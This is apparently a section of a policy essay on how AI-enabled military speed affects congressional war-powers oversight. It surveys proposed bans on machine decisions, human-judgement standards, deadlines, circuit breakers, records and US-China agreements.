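The checks were failing long before AI arrived, which is the strongest evidence against blaming it. Seven unauthorised or disputed conflicts ran past 60 days: the Persian Gulf, Somalia, Kosovo, Libya, the campaign against Islamic State, the boat strikes and Iran. Congress had at least two months to act on each, so speed does not explain why it failed to stop them.

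Law and politics explain these failures much better than speed does. The main causes were presidents' convenient readings of the law, judges' reluctance to rule, the veto, party loyalty and the wish of members of Congress to avoid hard votes. The American Constitution Society (2025) points out that presidents of both parties have used force without approval when no emergency required immediate action.

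An older case also shows that a president can respect the limits even when communication is very slow. After the ruler of Tripoli declared war on the United States in 1801, Thomas Jefferson sent ships to protect American trade. Ruhl recounts that Jefferson told Congress he could not go "beyond the line of defense" without its approval. News from the Mediterranean travelled by sailing ship, so Jefferson had a better excuse than any modern president to say he could not wait for Congress.

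A short operation may follow a long period of preparation, so its brevity alone doesn't show that speed defeated a check. President Carter had months to consult Congress about rescuing the hostages in Iran, and the military build-up before the capture of Nicolás Maduro also lasted months. Large wars also take time to prepare. American forces gathered for about five months before the 1991 Gulf War and about one month before the 2026 attack on Iran. Speed is a convincing explanation for a failed check only when the threat appears suddenly, as in some rescues, or when the president decides at the last moment.

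Political failures have been far more common, but speed still matters because it can make a check impossible. When politics causes a failure, a later Congress can decide differently, and voters can elect one that will. But even a Congress that unanimously opposes an automated exchange cannot intervene if the exchange is over in a second.

The predictions about AI are also more recent than most of the historical evidence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, still describe the growing use of AI in decisions to go to war as a prospect. The lack of a clear case so far is good evidence against the claim that AI has already broken the checks, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if governments let AI systems retaliate on their own.

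### Could AI speed up the overseers too?

AI could help the people checking military action as well as those planning attacks. It might compare a president's report with satellite images, find contradictions between official statements or explain a technical system to legislators who have few expert staff. There is little public evidence that any legislature has used AI to oversee military action more quickly, but there is no obvious technical reason why one couldn't.

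The benefit would depend on what takes the time. If a committee needs three days to study the evidence and two weeks to argue and vote, using AI to cut the study to one hour reduces the total from 17 days to just over 14. That could matter in a 38-day bombing campaign, but it would not help with a one-night strike. Faster study also would not persuade a reluctant senator or override a veto, and AI cannot analyse an operation that nobody has disclosed to the committee.

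AI might also help leaders avoid making a bad decision. In a brief that Erskine published, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders see when an adversary is acting out of fear and how their own actions may have contributed to that fear. They developed the idea through thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. They also warn that relying too much on AI could crowd out the personal contact that trust between leaders depends on. Their proposal is plausible when leaders have days to talk, but a president with only six minutes left would have little time to question the system's account of what the enemy was thinking.

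## Which changes would let oversight work at higher speed?

When a weapon can act within a second, legislators can influence it only by deciding beforehand what it may do. Some bills now before Congress try to do this. Other proposals would make legal deadlines harder to evade, build pauses into the weapons, or give investigators better records. A few governments have also begun to discuss common limits with their rivals.

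Any new American law on the subject needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Congress met this obstacle when it tried to end the Iran war. Sponsors therefore often attach their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which presidents rarely veto. President Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

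### Decisions that a machine may not make

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put three bans on uses of AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), they would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, from carrying out certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and from using lethal force through an autonomous weapon without appropriate human judgement.

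The bans follow a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Her bill would have let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", provided the system made no more errors than a trained person. The committee's version has no waiver.

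The error test is harder to apply than it looks, because the result would depend heavily on who designed the trial. Just Security reports that in early trials Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. That version would have failed the test, but a later one might pass a trial in clear weather and still fail one in snow.

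The nuclear ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Senator Markey and three House members from both parties sought the same ban in 2023. The ban would prevent the arrangement that worries Deeks, in which a government lets its nuclear command system decide when to retaliate. But the president would still have only about six minutes to decide, and software could still analyse the warning data and rank the options. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI warning would have complied with the ban. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

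Presidents may object that Congress cannot tell a commander in chief how to direct the armed forces. But the Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for the "government and regulation" of those forces, and a ban on machine decisions would not take any decision away from the president. The objection would be stronger against a rule that stopped a ship from defending itself in time.

None of the three bans mentions the decision to start a war. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* proposed requiring human control over all strategic decisions to escalate the violence in a theatre of operations. This comes closer to addressing the constitutional problem, but "escalation" is hard to define. One side may see shooting down a drone as routine defence and the other as an attack. A workable rule would probably have to list particular acts,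 such as striking another country's territory or its warning radars.

### Approval for a class of weapons or operations

Officials could also approve a whole category of action in advance. The Senate committee's text would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two tiers according to the risk to troops and civilians, and set the human judgement each tier requires. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would make a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. MeriTalk reports that this commander would keep ultimate authority over any use of force by the AI-enabled weapons the bill covers.

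These rules work like the general findings that presidents sign for covert action, where one decision covers many later ones. Lawyers and legislators could spend months considering a category of action, even if each decision to fire takes a second. As with findings, a broad category can permit almost anything, and conditions may change after approval. A category such as "intercepting missiles over open sea" would be much safer to approve in advance than "striking command posts".

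The bills differ on what should happen if Congress does nothing. A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some weapons from its legal and review requirements if the defence secretary found them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and people supervised them continuously. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress, and the exemption would apply unless Congress objected. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, said that when civilians' lives are at stake, it is better to make Congress "affirmatively vote to allow a system to be used".

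Chappell's version is also safer constitutionally. If a single committee or chamber could block a weapon by objecting, this would look like the legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. Congress could avoid this problem by banning a category of weapon in law and adding exceptions through later laws. If Congress then did nothing, the ban would stay in place, and the president would need to win enough votes to pass an exception.

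Congress could vote on uses of AI models and leave the testing of new versions to the Pentagon. It could not vote on each version, because it takes most of a year to pass a defence bill and the Pentagon wants to install new commercial models within 30 days.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last revised it in January 2023. Because the directive is policy, not law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress.

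The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", because the right level for a ship's missile defences would be far too low for an attack on a building. But an expert identified as González told Responsible Statecraft that without a definition the phrase was a loophole that could make Slotkin's bill meaningless. González has a point, particularly because outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies the standard. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

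The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not govern an automated counterattack on a computer network. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which arguably include software such as Maven that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike.

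On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an updated version of the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. He also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 wording stands until the Pentagon replaces it. The defence law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any change within 30 days, but Congress can reverse a change only by passing another law.

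Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants to write the human-judgement standard into law, which would effectively override the president's order, according to Small Wars Journal. The Senate committee's text incorporates much of Kelly's bill. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". They must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or stop it, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the situation in which they use it.

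This is an improvement, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a working stop control. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text still does not describe what human judgement would look like. The text also sets no minimum time, so an officer with two seconds and a stop button might satisfy it.

### Where the 2027 defence bill stands

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion price, he said, even though it included his provisions on AI. By 15 October, the full House had passed its own version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two versions treat military AI differently.

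| Subject | Senate committee's text | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People must be able to supervise, intervene in and stop the use of force | A revised directive must cover human responsibility and intervention |
| Targeting software | The rules cover military AI used in targeting | The revised directive must cover software that recommends or materially influences decisions on force |
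| Categories of system | Two tiers based on risk | The revised directive must set out the constraints for each category |
| Testing | Reviews during design and before use, and trials in realistic conditions | The revised directive must cover testing and training |
| Failures | A repository of incidents | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities |

The House would leave most of the content to the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, praised the Senate's draft and complained that the House's early draft failed to strengthen human control. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, similarly found the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate bill sometimes more rigid. Both chambers support wider military use of AI, and the Senate committee's draft even urges the Pentagon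 to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

On 8 December Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama put forward what appears to be the compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It meets Trump's request for defence spending but omits a further $350 billion the White House wanted (Carter, *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, 2026). The bill was not yet law. The Senate committee's limits on AI will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a text that contains them and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

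### Deadlines that enforce themselves

The defence bill's AI sections would not change the War Powers Resolution. The most ambitious attempt to change it is the National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy (Democrat), Mike Lee (Republican) and Bernie Sanders (independent) introduced in July 2021. Representatives Jim McGovern and Peter Meijer later introduced a House counterpart, the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act, but Congress passed neither bill.

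The Senate bill would cut the 60-day clock to 20 days. It would also define hostilities to include lethal or potentially lethal force in any domain, even if American forces use it remotely or the fighting is intermittent. Funding would end automatically for any operation that Congress had not authorised by the deadline. New authorisations would last two years.

The definition counters several arguments that presidents have used. Under it, the drone strikes in Libya, the attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the separate clashes in the Persian Gulf would all have counted as hostilities. It would also cover a cyberattack that could kill people, but probably not one that only destroyed data. Critics can fairly worry that a single defensive shot would start the clock. Congress could exempt isolated incidents, but presidents would then have a new reason to describe a long campaign as a series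 of them.

A 20-day clock would have changed the legal position in the Iran war. Counted from Trump's report of 2 March, it would have run out in the middle of the main bombing campaign, 16 days before the ceasefire, and Trump could not have claimed that day that the fighting was already over. At the average pace between the official counts, American forces had by 22 March struck roughly 8,500 of the more than 13,000 targets they would hit before the ceasefire.

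Shorter deadlines force Congress to vote when it knows least and when public support for a new war may be highest. Presidents were still relying on the hurried 2001 authorisation many years later. The two-year limit is a good remedy because it would make members vote again once they knew how the war was going.

The bill's automatic funding cut-off would spare members of Congress from having to vote to take money from troops who are already fighting, which they dislike doing. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act provides criminal penalties for officials who knowingly break that rule. A Pentagon finance officer might therefore refuse to pay for an operation even if the president's lawyers called it legal.

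Lawyers could still find ways around the cut-off, and the bill cannot completely prevent this. The money stops only after somebody decides that hostilities exist, and the executive makes that judgement first. Congress might also pass a general defence budget during the war, and government lawyers could treat it as fresh approval, as they did over Kosovo.

Presidents would also object that the Constitution lets them defend the country for as long as necessary. Government lawyers accepted in 1980 that Congress could generally impose a 60-day limit, but a 20-day limit would give a president less time to respond to an emergency. An exception for repelling a continuing attack would answer the objection in principle, but there would still be disputes about what counts as an attack.

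These changes would fix failures caused by vague wording and by Congress's silence. They would not constrain an air strike that ends in one night, or stop a Congress that supports the president from authorising the war.

### A five-second minimum

According to Just Security, the Senate bills do not specify how much time, information and independence people need for their involvement to protect anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack.

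The group based its choice of five seconds on two kinds of research. The lower limit comes from the studies of automated driving, in which people's understanding improved most between about three and seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on identifying friendly and enemy forces, which found that delays of around ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Because outdated information is not quite the same as time spent thinking, this finding only weakly supports an upper limit.

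The rule would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles and ships. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, or require longer reviews, for example where many civilians are nearby.

The main objection is that any delay gives an adversary an advantage. If China or Russia fields weapons that fire as soon as they find a target, an American crew that must wait five seconds may lose. The group acknowledges that this could happen but replies that forces already operate with delays from slow data links and poor communications. It adds that the Aegis and Patriot systems give their operators a few seconds to intervene.

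How much the delay matters depends on the target. Five seconds makes little difference when an aircraft that has been flying for hours attacks a building, but it matters a great deal against a small drone carrying explosives, which covers 250 metres in that time at 180 kilometres an hour. Such a drone is both an aircraft and an incoming weapon, so the rule would need to state clearly that crews may shoot at once.

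Too much speed can also endanger the side that has it, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator, similarly warned in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June that a rushed rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited human judgement.

A more serious weakness is that a five-second minimum would change very little. Even at the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each member of a team of 20 would have 72 seconds per target. The rule would slow the work only if one person made every decision, in which case the maximum would fall from 1,000 decisions an hour to 720. The 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described would also have met the rule, and the Patriot attack on the British Tornado probably would have too.

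A timer also cannot make officers look at the evidence, because they could wait five seconds without reading it. The rule would be most useful for stopping a machine from firing before a person has seen its recommendation. A limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour would probably do more to protect civilians from hurried approvals. At ten an hour, the officer would have an average of six minutes for each target. Commanders who wanted more attacks would have to assign more reviewers, which would cost money but need not slow the campaign.

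Just Security found nothing in the proposed legislation about the pace and scale of AI-assisted operations, and noted that the military tends to resist limits on either. Limiting pace would also raise a harder constitutional question than banning certain weapons, because deciding how fast to fight a war is close to the core of military command. Congress would have a stronger constitutional case for setting staffing and review standards that apply in both peace and war.

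### Pauses modelled on stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent usually closes the market for the day. The pause gives people time to find out whether prices are falling because of bad news or because trading programs are reacting to one another.

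Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft Directive 3000.09, compared trading with war in *Army of None* (2018). An exchange can stop everyone from trading, but no outside authority can make two armies stop at once.

A government can still put a circuit breaker in its own systems. It might let a cyber defence tool block intruders without limit but strike back at most five times before a person has to renew its authority. If two such tools each took one second to respond, their exchange would end after about ten seconds. Without a limit, they could exchange 3,600 strikes in an hour. A circuit breaker would work even if nobody noticed the problem in time, unlike the manual stop that the Senate committee's text would require for weapons.

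The tempo objection applies here too, because an opponent without a circuit breaker could keep attacking during the pause. Pausing only retaliation, and not defence, mostly answers it. The tool would continue to block attacks, and the country would be unable to retaliate for a few minutes, which is a small loss for a government that can survive the attack.

Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before the next halt. A commander who expected an automatic pause might use as much force as possible before it began. The limit should therefore depend on the damage or the type of target as well as the number of attacks.

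A circuit breaker would give leaders time to learn about a war their machines had started by accident. It would not prevent a first strike that did unacceptable damage before the pause, and it would not stop a president from starting a war deliberately.

### Records and earlier notice

Most of the Senate proposals would require better records. Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, Schiff's would create repositories for incidents and system failures, and Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. The Senate committee's text would require weapons to store the data and logic behind each choice of target. It also provides for a repository that would include near misses, which may reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

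The strike on the school in Minab shows why a log of technical faults may not be enough. By July 2026, according to Just Security, reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, although the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. Such a log might not show this, because the software may have worked as intended. Investigators would need to know who saw the warnings, when, and why they went ahead.

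Just Security makes the related criticism that few of the bills specifically require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too much on the software. It would help to know how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one, two figures missing from the Pentagon's January memorandum. If officers spent a median of four seconds on each target and rejected one in 1,000, Congress would have good reason to doubt that they were exercising judgement.

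Software can log most of this automatically, which would address the objection the military may raise that logging takes time. The Pentagon already protects large quantities of secret data, which would address the objection that detailed records could help an enemy who steals them. Finding people to examine the records is harder. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

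Records also arrive too late to stop the action they describe. Congress could start the 48-hour reporting period when the president gives the order, with a call to the Gang of Eight if secrecy is essential. This would help more than cutting the limit to 24 hours, which would still allow the report to come the day after a one-night raid. Presidents will object that Congress leaks, as Trump said after the capture of Maduro, and no reform can entirely remove that risk.

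Congress needs notice when someone changes the rules for automated weapons. The reports it already receives on delegated cyber powers are a useful model. A similar rule could require the Pentagon to tell the committees before it lets a system attack a new type of target or act without approval. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon delay notice of some capabilities when disclosure could endanger national security. Without a fixed limit on the delay, that exception could lead to a dispute like the long one over "timely" notice of covert action.

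Better records and earlier notice would help when Congress does not know what the executive has done or cannot understand how the executive's software works, but they would not make a reluctant majority act on what it learned.

### Agreements between rivals

If both sides accepted the same limits, neither would put itself at a speed disadvantage. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is not backed by a treaty and includes no means of inspection. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning and in planning nuclear attacks.

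Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's more general account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

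The reported understanding would cover far more decisions than the nuclear statement, but "involved" is broad enough to include both an officer who approves a target after two seconds and an engineer who wrote the rules a year earlier. If the two governments want to restrain automated retaliation, they will need to specify which decisions require a person and whether that person must decide at the time rather than in advance.

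The usual objection to such promises is that they are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't see whether a launcher waits for a human order, and a government can change the software overnight. That is a good reason not to rely on a pledge for protection, but a weaker reason to refuse to make one, because a leader who fears losing control of nuclear weapons has an interest in keeping the promise even if the other side cheats.

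Rivals can also agree on how to communicate after an accident, which requires much less trust. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, official messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could help a government explain that an automated attack was a mistake, provided both sides' systems stop long enough for someone to call.

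Britain hopes to involve more countries. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, China and Russia, but not Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Its members would have to decide whether "human oversight" applies to their armed forces, because governments often exempt national security from general rules on AI.
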